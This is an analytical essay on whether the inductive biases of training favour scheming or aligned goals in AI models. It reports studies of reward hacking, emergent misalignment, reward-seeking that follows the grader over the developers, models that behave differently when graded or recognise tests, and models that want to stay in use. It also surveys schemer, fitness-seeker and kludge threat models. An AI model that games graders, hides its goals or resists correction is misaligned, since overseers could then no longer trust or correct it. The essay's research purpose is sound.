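Some networks don't learn in stages. Zhang and colleagues don't generally expect stages from tanh networks, or from networks with large random starting weights. A small design choice can also remove them. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) restates a result that linear attention with separate "key" and "query" matrices learns one pattern in the data at a time, starting with the strongest, but learns everything in a single drop in the loss if one matrix replaces the two. According to the paper, a model stuck too long at one saddle may finish training before it learns more complex features.

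There are fewer results for deep nonlinear networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* proves only a modest bias towards low rank, and only for the escape from the first saddle. In the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer 16 is at least twice any other, which doesn't guarantee that the layer is close to rank 1.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long the first plateau lasts when the units are smooth. Its length depends mainly on how many layers start with small weights. It grows like $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ with two such layers and like $1/\varepsilon^2$ with four, where $\varepsilon$ is the starting scale. For a scale of 0.01, these factors are about 4.6 and 10,000. They also found that a network with a single output leaves the first saddle with all the target's features at once, mixed in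 fixed proportions, so it wouldn't start out with one clean proxy.

### Rules that are hard to reach

A strong signal isn't always enough, because some rules give gradient descent nothing to build on. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) introduces a measure of this called the *leap*. Write a function of yes-or-no inputs as a sum of products, and add the products one at a time in the most convenient order. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that has to come in at a single step. The function

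$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

has a leap of 1, because each product adds one input to those before it. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ alone has a leap of 3.

The paper conjectures that when a function depends on only a few of $d$ inputs, the time needed to learn it grows roughly like

$$d^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)}.$$

With 100 inputs, that is about 10,000 for the sum and a million for the single product. A product of ten inputs would take about $10^{20}$, but adding all the shorter products leading up to it would reduce that to about 10,000. The single product takes far longer to learn even though its program is shorter. The paper proves a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks learning certain functions of Gaussian inputs, with extra assumptions about the training.

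Hubinger's route to scheming resembles the low-leap function. Knowledge of the world, planning ability and rough proxies all earn reward before the model starts to scheme, so only the long-term goal remains to be learned. If training had to produce all of these at once, gradient descent would have little signal to follow.

The last step could still be a problem because gradient descent changes weights gradually. It will push a model to care more about later episodes only if caring about them slightly already earns more reward than before. When someone asked how a pointer could replace the proxies this way, Hubinger answered that a new circuit can take over gradually as it proves better at choosing actions. This is plausible for a pointer because it can be useful while it is still weak. It is less clear that a long-term goal could take over gradually, since it may give the model no reason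 to comply with training until it outweighs the short-term one.

### After the network fits its data

Training can keep changing a network after it fits its data. Grokking is the best-known example, and two sets of theorems describe when a late phase of training undoes the effects of an early one.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, studied smooth homogeneous networks with large starting weights and slight weight decay. While the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction is enough to fit the data, so the network stays in the kernel regime. Weight decay meanwhile shrinks the weights exponentially. If they start at scale $\alpha$ and the decay strength is $\lambda$, they reach ordinary size at a time of about

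$$\frac{\ln\alpha}{\lambda}.$$

Just before that time, the network is still at the early solution, and shortly afterward it reaches a KKT point of the smallest-norm or widest-margin problem. With $\alpha = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, the change happens at about 4,600 units of time. As $\alpha$ grows, the change takes up a smaller fraction of the time before it.

In one experiment, a network had to complete a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. It fitted those entries in about ten steps but got the rest right only after about a million steps. In theory, the early solution fills every unknown entry with zero. Any run that stopped between those two points would have kept a solution close to that one.

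The late phase of training can also make a network less accurate on new examples. Lyu and colleagues built a classification task where the data suits the early bias towards a wide L2 margin but not the later bias towards a wide L1 margin. The network reached 100% accuracy on new examples, but with more training it fell to nearly 50%, no better than guessing. They call this "misgrokking".

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a more general result that doesn't need large starting weights. With very slight weight decay $\lambda$, training first goes where it would have gone without any. Then, around time $1/\lambda$, it starts to drift through the connected set of equally good solutions in the direction that reduces the L2 norm fastest, as the toy model from the background section did.

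The late phase therefore erases the early solution only under certain conditions. Something must keep moving the weights after the model fits the data. In regression, Boursier and colleagues know of no grokking without weight decay, while in classification the slow growth of the margin can have the same effect. A continuous path of solutions that fit the data equally well must connect the early solution to the later one, and the norm must fall along the whole path, because otherwise the drift can stop at a local minimum. Training must also last long enough. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and bounded weights, which excludes ReLU networks and classifiers that separate their data perfectly, though a small ReLU network showed the same two phases in an experiment.

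### Could an early goal last?

The table sets the steps of Hubinger's argument beside the closest results.

| Step | Closest result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns rough proxies before exact rules | Strong modes and inputs come first | Proved for simple linear networks with small starting weights |
| It understands its training before its proxies are perfect | None | Hubinger's judgement about where the reward comes from |
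| Stretching a proxy into a long-term goal is a short, rewarding step | Leap complexity, by analogy | Not shown |
| The goal then stays fixed | With weight decay, solutions drift towards a smaller norm | The drift is proved for smooth losses with bounded weights |

The last row counts against the idea that proxies crystallise. Hubinger mentions regularisation as an exception, but the theorem by Boursier and colleagues covers the case where only regularisation is left to change the weights, and they keep moving. If a schemer would get the same reward whether it wanted coins or paperclips, weight decay would gradually favour whichever goal the network can store with smaller weights, so the order of learning would matter less and the smallest norm would matter again.

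How much the weights can drift depends on the length of the run. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight-decay constant of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of every weight. If nothing counteracts this, a weight falls to 37% of its size after about 33,000 steps and to 5% after 100,000. A long pretraining run can easily last longer than that, so we can't assume training always stops before weight decay has an effect. But these theorems describe a network that already fits its training data, and a pretraining run that sees most of its data once is still learning when it ends, so it may not have learned the weaker modes and harder rules.

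A schemer also needs *some* long-term goal to have a reason to behave well in training. If weight decay started to erase the goal, the model's behaviour would get worse and the gradient would restore the goal. But the gradient wouldn't keep the goal's content fixed, so a schemer might drift from one long-term goal to another without ever becoming aligned.

Weight decay could turn a schemer into an aligned model only if the aligned model had smaller weights and a path of equally well-behaved models connected the two. Halfway along, the model might have a weaker reason to behave well in training and only a rough version of the training objective. If it behaved worse as a result, the gradient would push it back. The same effect would keep an aligned model from becoming a schemer, so whichever training reached first could last even if the other had smaller weights.

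## Does fine-tuning select for closeness to the pretrained weights?

Most of the theorems so far describe networks that start from small or random weights, but alignment training usually starts from a pretrained model. If fine-tuning ends at a solution close to the pretrained weights, a goal's chance of being selected depends on what the pretrained model already contains. The length of the goal's description and the norm of the weights that implement it may matter much less.

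"Closeness" can mean three things. *Distance in weights* is the norm of the change. The *rank of the update* is the number of independent directions in the change to a weight matrix. *Output divergence* compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to the same outputs. A change can be large by one measure and small by another. In a model that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, changing $(w_1, w_2)$ from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) moves the weights by about 9 but changes no output. Adding 5 to one entry of a large matrix is an update of rank 1 and norm 5, while adding 0.001 to each of 1,000 diagonal entries is an update of rank 1,000 and norm about 0.03.

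### The nearest perfect fit

If the earlier toy model with two weights is instead given inputs (1, 1) and correct answer 2, gradient descent on squared error from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), the perfect fit with the smallest norm. From (4, 0) it ends at (3, −1), which has a norm of about 3.2 instead of 1.4. Every step is along (1, 1), so training stops at the perfect fit closest to where it began.

Gunasekar and colleagues show that this holds for every linear model with squared error, for any batch size and any learning rate that lets training converge to a perfect fit. The smallest-norm theorem is the case where training starts at zero. They also prove a version for mirror descent, a family of optimisers that measure distance in other ways. Each optimiser ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point by its own measure.

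The two solutions behave differently on new inputs. For (1, −1), the model that started at (4, 0) outputs 4 both before and after training, while the model that started at zero outputs 0. Fine-tuning a linear model in this way doesn't change its outputs on inputs perpendicular to all the training inputs, so those outputs depend only on the starting weights.

With the logistic loss, the margin theorems guarantee that the starting weights eventually stop mattering, but this can take a very long time. If the example (1, 1) has the answer "yes" and training starts at (4, 0), the weights after a million units of time are about (9.3, 5.3), whereas the widest-margin rule would make them equal.

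A deep network isn't linear, but if fine-tuning moves its weights only slightly, it stays in the kernel regime, where its outputs change almost linearly with the weights:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0).$$

In fine-tuning, $\theta_0$ is the pretrained weights, so the nearest-fit theorem applies to the change $\theta - \theta_0$. The neural tangent kernel at $\theta_0$ determines how a correction on one input spreads to other inputs. Raising the output on one training example $x$ by 1 raises the output on another input $x'$ by $K(x', x)/K(x, x)$. Pretraining has shaped this kernel, so the outputs on two inputs that a random network would treat as unrelated may now change together.

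### How long a starting point lasts

In practice, the result of training doesn't always depend on the starting weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from random weights of 25 different sizes and compared their accuracy on new images. The table shows the accuracy gap between the best and worst starting sizes for a nine-layer network trained with batches of 128 images.

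| Training method | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent, learning rate 0.001, 300 passes | 26.5 |
| The same, 5,000 passes | About 26 |
| Adam, AdamW and Muon, learning rate 0.001 | 4.0 to 4.7 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, learning rate 0.01, strong L2 penalty | 0.3 |
| A standard well-tuned recipe | 0.0 |

In the first row, networks from every starting size fitted at least 99.5% of the training images, so fitting the data doesn't remove the effect of starting size. Training for longer at the same low learning rate doesn't remove it either. Das and colleagues argue that the effect fades with accumulated regularisation rather than with the number of passes through the data. For weight decay, they measure this accumulation as the decay constant times the sum of all the learning rates. At a value of 0.94, a gap of 17.4 points remained, while at 4.7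 the gap was less than one point.

This is evidence against closeness to the start as a general rule, but the same clock suggests that fine-tuning is an exception. With a decay constant of 0.1, pretraining for 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 gives a reading of 3, while fine-tuning for 6,000 steps at 0.00002 gives 0.012. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam have a faster clock, the sum of the learning rates, but it reaches only 0.12 in the fine-tuning run, compared with roughly 90 in the Adam runs in the table. The clocks are rules of thumb derived from simpler models, and the experiments varied only the overall size of the starting weights, so I wouldn't trust the exact numbers for a language model. Still, a gap this large makes it plausible that pretraining removes most of the influence of its random starting weights, while fine-tuning preserves most of the influence of the pretrained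 ones.

### Cheap features and expensive ones

Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, worked out what fine-tuning prefers in diagonal linear networks with multipliers $\beta_i$. They pretrained a network from tiny weights on one task, reset its second layer to a small value $\gamma$, and then trained it on another task with squared error and infinitely small steps. It ends at the perfect fit with the smallest value of

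$$\sum_i a_i\, q\!\left(\frac{2\beta_i}{a_i}\right), \qquad a_i = |\beta_i^{\text{pre}}| + \gamma^2,$$

where $\beta_i^{\text{pre}}$ is the multiplier that pretraining gave to input $i$, and $q$ is the function from Woodworth and colleagues' formula. In that formula every input had the same starting scale. Here pretraining sets a separate scale for each input, and inputs with a large scale are cheap to use. If $\gamma$ is 0.01, a multiplier of 1 costs about 0.93 on an input that already had a multiplier of 1, and about 17.8 on an input that pretraining ignored.

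This can reverse a preference for short solutions. Suppose a network has eleven inputs and one training example. In that example, the first input is 1, the other ten are 0.1 each, and the correct answer is 1. Without pretraining, the formula gives a network that relies almost entirely on the first input. If pretraining gave the other ten inputs multipliers of 1, fine-tuning gives each of them about 0.87 and the first input 0.13. Fine-tuning favors the ten-input rule over the one-input rule because pretraining had already built it.

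For two-layer ReLU networks, Lippl and Lindsey assumed that fine-tuning minimises the squared change in the weights, which nobody has proved for gradient descent on such networks. Under that assumption, reusing a pretrained unit adds little to the squared change if the unit's direction hardly has to change. They also found an intermediate regime in which fine-tuning tends to reuse only a small subset of the pretrained features. They saw signs of this in an image network only after shrinking its weights before fine-tuning, but saw them in a vision transformer without any adjustment.

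### Small changes in what a model outputs

Reinforcement learning may keep a model close in a different sense. In *policy gradient* methods, the model produces answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn more reward than average. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this favours solutions with a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. For a new distribution $\pi$ and an original one $\pi_0$, that is

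$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log_2 \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and the reward accepts B and C. Removing A and keeping the ratio of B to C gives B 75% and C 25%. This distribution has the smallest divergence from the original, about 1.3 bits, of all those that only produce accepted answers. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all answer C would result in a divergence of about 3.3 bits.

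Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among the distributions that always earn full reward, policy gradient reaches the one closest to the pretrained model. The proof assumes finitely many outputs, a reward of 0 or 1, and available distributions that form an exponential family. The result is analogous to sampling weights at random, with the pretrained model's probabilities in place of parameter volume.

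But the proof also assumes that each round refits the model almost completely to its rewarded answers, whereas real policy-gradient steps are small. If training adjusts one score per answer by plain gradient ascent, B's score at first rises three times as fast as C's, because the model produces B three times as often. By the time 99% of the answers are right, B is more than 20 times as common as C, and the ratio keeps growing. Small steps can therefore amplify whichever rewarded behaviour was initially more common. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge the separate problem that neural networks don't generally form an exponential family.

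Their experiments don't depend on the proof. They trained a model with three billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, without any penalty for divergence. Reinforcement learning left its other abilities almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning to the same accuracy damaged them. In a small image task, the divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for three measures of weight change. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%. The 96% and 71% figures use $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, the reverse of the divergence in the theorem, although the theorem's version did nearly as well in the image task.

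In the same image task, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This supports the explanation, since it separates small divergence from other features of reinforcement learning. The rank of the updates did not explain the differences in forgetting, because every method produced full-rank updates.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across models, methods and datasets. In some comparisons, a larger divergence didn't come with more forgetting.

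Very long reinforcement learning could also behave differently. The language-model runs in *RL's Razor* made a single pass over their training prompts. Even the ideal theorem guarantees only the closest model among those that earn full reward. After training on thousands of hard tasks, that model may be far from the original.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, put the original rate of harmful answers at roughly 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and 4.7% for an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither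 did fine-tuning on insecure code that the prompts framed as educational, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes.

The training data require only insecure code. Harmful answers about medicine or politics are extra behaviour, so a program written from scratch would presumably be shorter without them. But a pretrained model already represents malicious characters from its training text, and strengthening one of them may change the weights less than building a new rule that applies only to code.

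*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the general and narrow solutions directly and found the general one more efficient and more stable. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules on a model trained to give risky financial advice, and none led to a clearly better-behaved model with an equal or lower training loss. This fits the idea that the general solution is easy to reach, but it doesn't prove that the narrow one is hard to find by other means.

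In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the model before fine-tuning to predict where misbehaviour would appear afterwards. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in that model's internal activity. Nearer prompts drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is roughly what the kernel account predicts, since a correction most affects inputs that the pretrained model treats as similar to the training example. However, the reported correlations use the best layer for each model, and the automated judge agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of about 0.6).

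Their other results are evidence against the idea that every dataset activates the same "evil" character. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. The directions in activation space associated with misalignment were also nearly unrelated between a model trained on bad medical advice and one trained on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical-advice model made the medical-advice model more misaligned.

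The fine-tuning method also matters. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes a pretrained matrix and trains only an addition to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a rank-1 addition has 2,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Developers choose this limit on rank, so it is not an implicit bias. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with LoRA and by updating all the weights. With LoRA, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when all the weights were trained.

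They suggest that the malicious character is a shortcut that low-capacity methods need but full fine-tuning doesn't. They also tried full fine-tuning with a penalty on distance from the starting weights, and concluded that the update's rank structure mattered rather than its size. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made over 20% of answers misaligned, so more capacity doesn't always keep the effect narrow. The study covers one family of models, and some results come from a single random seed.

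*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is brittle, and that a few good examples seemed to cure it almost instantly only because of differences in dataset features such as response length.

### Do models spring back?

The nearest-fit theorem is about distance from the weights where the most recent round of training started. If developers align a model and someone else then fine-tunes it, under the theorem fine-tuning favours weights near the aligned model, with no pull towards the pretrained one. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that there is such a pull, which they call elasticity.

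The theorem treats a model as an ideal compressor of all its training data. When a small new dataset is added, compression of each older dataset gets worse at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are a million times larger than the alignment data, compression of the alignment data gets worse about a million times as fast. The theorem assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include the pretraining data, so nothing in the loss rewards the model for continuing to compress them well. The proof also assumes a particular kind of data distribution and doesn't analyse gradient descent.

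The experiments provide more direct evidence. Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each on text that another had produced. Training on text from an earlier version gave a lower loss than training on text from a later one in all 27 comparisons, although some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). Earlier versions may write more predictable text, which could explain part of the difference without any pull towards the earlier version.

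They also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe or positive examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe or negative ones. Models trained on more safe or positive examples lost that behaviour faster at first, and then the decline slowed. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. This shows that a little fine-tuning can undo alignment quickly, but because the later examples directly trained the opposite behaviour, it is weak evidence that models return to their pretrained behaviour on their own.

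Zhang and colleagues found a more suggestive result when they fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. Good chemistry answers contain no malicious character for fine-tuning to strengthen, so the fine-tuning may simply have weakened the effects of earlier safety training.

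### The length of a change

These results suggest a different measure of simplicity for fine-tuning, the *conditional description length* $K(g \mid M)$, which is the length of the shortest program that produces $g$ when given $M$ as input. If $M$ is the pretrained model and $g$ the fine-tuned one, this is the length of the shortest description of how to get from $M$ to $g$. Carlsmith's numbered list of concepts and the copy of *Hamlet* were informal versions of the same idea.

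A goal can be short in the abstract and still take many bits to specify by this measure. Suppose a pretrained model in its training environment would act on a wish to please its developers one time in 1,000, and on a wish to maximise hydrogen one time in a billion. In a code based on the model's own probabilities, the first takes about 10 bits to specify and the second about 30, even though "maximise hydrogen" is only two words. If both received the same reward, the ideal version of RL's Razor would leave the first a million times as likely as the second. This gives a reason for Carlsmith's doubt that training on gold coins would produce a model that wants hydrogen.

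Selecting for closeness to the pretrained weights wouldn't necessarily favour aligned models. Pretraining text contains many helpful assistants, but also many stories about machines that deceive their makers to survive or escape. A schemer with one of these motives might also be close to the pretrained weights. So might a model whose goal is a pointer to what the developers want, if pretraining has already taught it what that is, as Kirk's objection implies.

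Drake and Eberstadt's result on *inoculation* fits this picture. Developers add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out when they use the model. This cut the misalignment rate from 4.75% to zero. The instruction already accounts for the insecure code, so fine-tuning is less likely to change the model's character.

The closest theorem is still Lippl and Lindsey's, which covers networks whose features are single inputs, not concepts or motives. However, researchers can estimate the pretrained model's probabilities by sampling, which they can't do for ordinary description length. A motive that appears once in 1,000 runs would show up in a few thousand samples if it shows in what the model writes. Sampling couldn't distinguish two motives that lead to exactly the same text.

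## Can a bias over weights or functions rank one goal above another?

Suppose someone proved that training always finds the solution with the smallest norm, the shortest program, or the smallest change from the pretrained weights. To predict from this whether training produces a schemer, we would still need to know how an aligned goal and a schemer's goal score on that measure. Knowing this is the first of the four conditions for a useful theorem, and it may be the hardest to meet.

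### A tie on almost every measure

The theorems rank weights or functions. Suppose a model has two pieces of information about a possible action, $d$ and $g$. Let $d$ be 1 if the developers want the action and −1 if they don't. Let $g$ be 1 if the *grader*, the automated process that scores the model's outputs, rewards the action and −1 if it doesn't. If the grader rewards exactly the actions the developers want, then $d = g$ on every training example, so a model that outputs $d$ and a model that outputs $g$ behave identically in training.

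Each of these functions copies one input. They have the same degree, sensitivity, bottleneck rank, circuit size and program length. Even if we proved that training minimises any of these quantities, we couldn't use that to predict which model we would get.

The norm can break the tie only if we also know how strongly the network already represents each preference. Suppose the grader's preference, $g$, appears inside the network as a signal of strength 1, and the developers' preference, $d$, as a signal of strength 0.5. Gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero, then ends with weights of 0.8 and 0.4 on the two signals, so the output is $0.8g + 0.2d$. If the grader and the developers later disagree, the output will be closer to the grader's preference. If the strengths were swapped, it would be closer to the developers', although the smallest-norm theorem is true in both cases.

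Two models that behave identically on every possible input are equally safe, so the best reply is that a ranking of functions is enough. But a goal doesn't determine a function by itself. A schemer that believes it is still in training acts like an aligned model, while one with the same goal and better information may not. Each goal therefore corresponds to many functions, one for each combination of beliefs and abilities, and which goal scores lower on a complexity measure may depend on the combination.

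### The network's own vocabulary

Description length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. For any two general-purpose languages A and B,

$$|K_A(g) - K_B(g)| \le c \quad \text{for every } g,$$

where $c$ is roughly the length of a program that translates between them. A few thousand bits hardly matter for a trillion-bit model. They matter a great deal for two goals that differ by 50 bits, because one language could have a single command for "do what the developers intend" and another a single command for "make paperclips".

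A defender of the simplicity argument can answer by measuring goals in terms of the concepts a model already has, as Carlsmith's numbered list and the conditional description length do. This makes the question meaningful, but the answer depends on what the model learned earlier, which developers can change.

According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, Chloe Li and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program trained two identical models on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie de Meaux. The first model's documents explained these preferences by pro-American values, and the second's explained them by affordability. After fine-tuning, the first model took pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in areas such as art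 and fashion.

A fixed ranking of values by length would have predicted the same result for both models. The experiment also suggests that the links between a model's concepts matter, as well as which concepts it has. The training documents had to present the preferences as a consequence of the values, not just include both.

### Where is the goal?

Hubinger's comparison adds up the lengths of a world model, an optimisation procedure and an objective. If a network has no separate objective, the term for the objective's length doesn't refer to anything.

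Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a model that is hard to fit into Hubinger's scheme. In work published in August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, and it learned to hack and cheat on graded tasks. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the regular model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape to the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

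A model's goal might be to score highly whenever someone is grading it, with ordinary good behaviour the rest of the time. Or it might have no goal, only one set of habits for graded tasks and another for everything else. These descriptions differ in length, and the model's behaviour doesn't show which one matches its weights.

One reply is that goals may still be identifiable inside the network. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* treats motivations as high-level features that sit between the model's inputs and the lower-level features that choose each token. If that is right, researchers could find these features and compare them. The evidence so far is mixed, since Li, Dai and colleagues found that the direction for misalignment caused by medical advice was nearly unrelated to the direction for misalignment caused by insecure code.

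Another reply is to score the whole model rather than its parts. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) does this for an agent that learns to reach a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. Next it always headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Its *regret*, the reward it lost compared with the best policy, fell in steps while its estimated learning coefficient rose in steps.

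By this measure, heading for the corner is simpler than heading for the cheese, as a goal-selection argument would predict. But it earns less reward, so the agent eventually abandons it. A schemer and an aligned model, by contrast, might earn the same reward, and their goals might make up so little of the model that no existing bound could distinguish them, as with the trillion-bit program.

A more general objection, raised by a commenter in an online discussion about generalisation, is that "inductive bias" usually refers to something at a much lower level of abstraction than scheming. The researcher who started the discussion agreed and tries to avoid the term for that reason. A low-level bias can still have high-level consequences. For example, the widest-margin criterion predicts the rotations in networks that do modular addition. But Morwani and colleagues could write down that task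 exactly and train on every possible question, which nobody can do for a goal.

### Selection by behaviour, and everything else

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris avoid most of these problems in Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* by defining motivations through behaviour. A model has a motivation for X if it tends to choose actions that it believes will lead to X. Nothing in the weights has to resemble a motivation, and X can be as small as a closing bracket after every opening one.

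Their prediction has two parts. The first is how much a motivation's actions cause that motivation to gain influence over the AI, which in reinforcement learning mostly means how much reward the actions earn. The second, the *implicit priors*, covers whatever else makes some motivations more likely than others, including simplicity and what the model learned in pretraining.

Three kinds of motivation can earn the most reward possible. *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or influence after training, for its own sake. *Schemers* want influence after training as a means to something else, such as paperclips in the long run. *Kludges* are collections of narrower motivations, such as passing tests when coding and pleasing the user when chatting, that together earn full reward. All three behave the same way in training, so only the implicit priors can favour one over another.

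An aligned model may earn less reward than the others, because if some of the tests that grade its code are wrong, it can lose reward by writing the code its developers wanted. Suppose each training step multiplies a motivation's influence by $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward it earns. A motivation that starts with $2^{50}$ times the influence of another (a 50-bit advantage) but earns 0.01 less reward per step loses that advantage in about 3,500 steps. If the two earn the same reward, the advantage lasts throughout training. Simplicity therefore matters most when rewards are equal, and even a small flaw in the grader can outweigh it.

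Mallen doesn't expect training to reach the highest reward. Current models often finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some of the cheats that would have earned more reward, so they stay closer to their pretrained behaviour.

The post lists counting and speed among the implicit priors, and commenters questioned both. One wrote that counting arguments are invalid unless they are grounded in the network's own prior, which is also where the exchange between Belrose and Hubinger ended. Another pointed out that slow reasoning seems to count against a motivation only if it lowers the reward, which would make speed a selection pressure rather than a prior. A third agreed about penalties on length but noted that the limit set by a transformer's depth applies regardless of the reward.

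### A part that training could remove

A bias towards small weights might help in one comparison of goals, between a schemer and a fitness-seeker. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a schemer needs extra computation to check that seeking reward still serves its long-term goal, and to stop if it doesn't. Training never uses the instruction to stop, so the weights that encode it might shrink away and leave a fitness-seeker.

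If the fitness-seeker is just the schemer with a part removed, nobody has to compare two unrelated goals or choose a language for describing them. Weight decay would tend to shrink a part that makes no difference to training behaviour, as long as the part can shrink gradually.

But this works only if the model has a habit of seeking reward that doesn't depend on the long-term goal. Otherwise the gradient will restore the goal, as it would if weight decay started to erase it. Even if training does turn a schemer into a fitness-seeker, the model still isn't aligned.

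Fitness-seekers also differ among themselves. In reinforcement learning, an action at time $t$ is usually reinforced according to its *return*,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots,$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. One model might want the highest total reward for the whole episode, while another wants the highest return for its current action. With a single reward at the end and no discount, the two are equal, so training can't tell these models apart.

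A third might want to remain in use after training, even if that means getting less reward. Developers could identify the reward-seeker with an "honest test", which truthfully offers the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward on the current episode should accept if it trusts the offer, while one that wants to stay in use should refuse. Redwood Research warns that training against what these tests reveal may just replace reward-seekers with models that want to stay in use.

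### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives a way to separate $d$ from $g$ in real language models. It defines *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

Højmark and colleagues fine-tune two copies of a model, each on a different set of synthetic documents. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then give both copies a coding task that a model can finish only by breaking an explicit promise. They use documents instead of a prompt because a model might not believe such claims in a prompt, or might recognise them as a test.

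They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that trained only for capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developers would instead break the promise more often in the right-hand column. The late checkpoint clearly follows the grader, and the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Both versions of the documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before, so they also seem to have made honesty more salient in general. The gap between the versions is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

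The result extends beyond honesty. In 14 coding evaluations, Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs about who prefers which coding style, such as double quotes. The models' tendency to side with the grader generally rose during the run, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

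The method doesn't identify schemers, because a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake would change its behaviour in the same way as one that wants approval in order to avoid being modified. Some models also recognise the setup. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code the user preferred.

The effect may also depend on the training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't undermine the o3 result, but it suggests that this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

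### Is breadth a kind of simplicity?

Højmark and colleagues suggest that reward-seeking grows because working out what the grader wants helps in many different environments. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues present Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures of this kind make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. They want these measurements to give researchers a shared way to test the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject. The framework deals with how often a model shows a trait, so applying it to a goal requires a way to tell when the model is acting on that goal.

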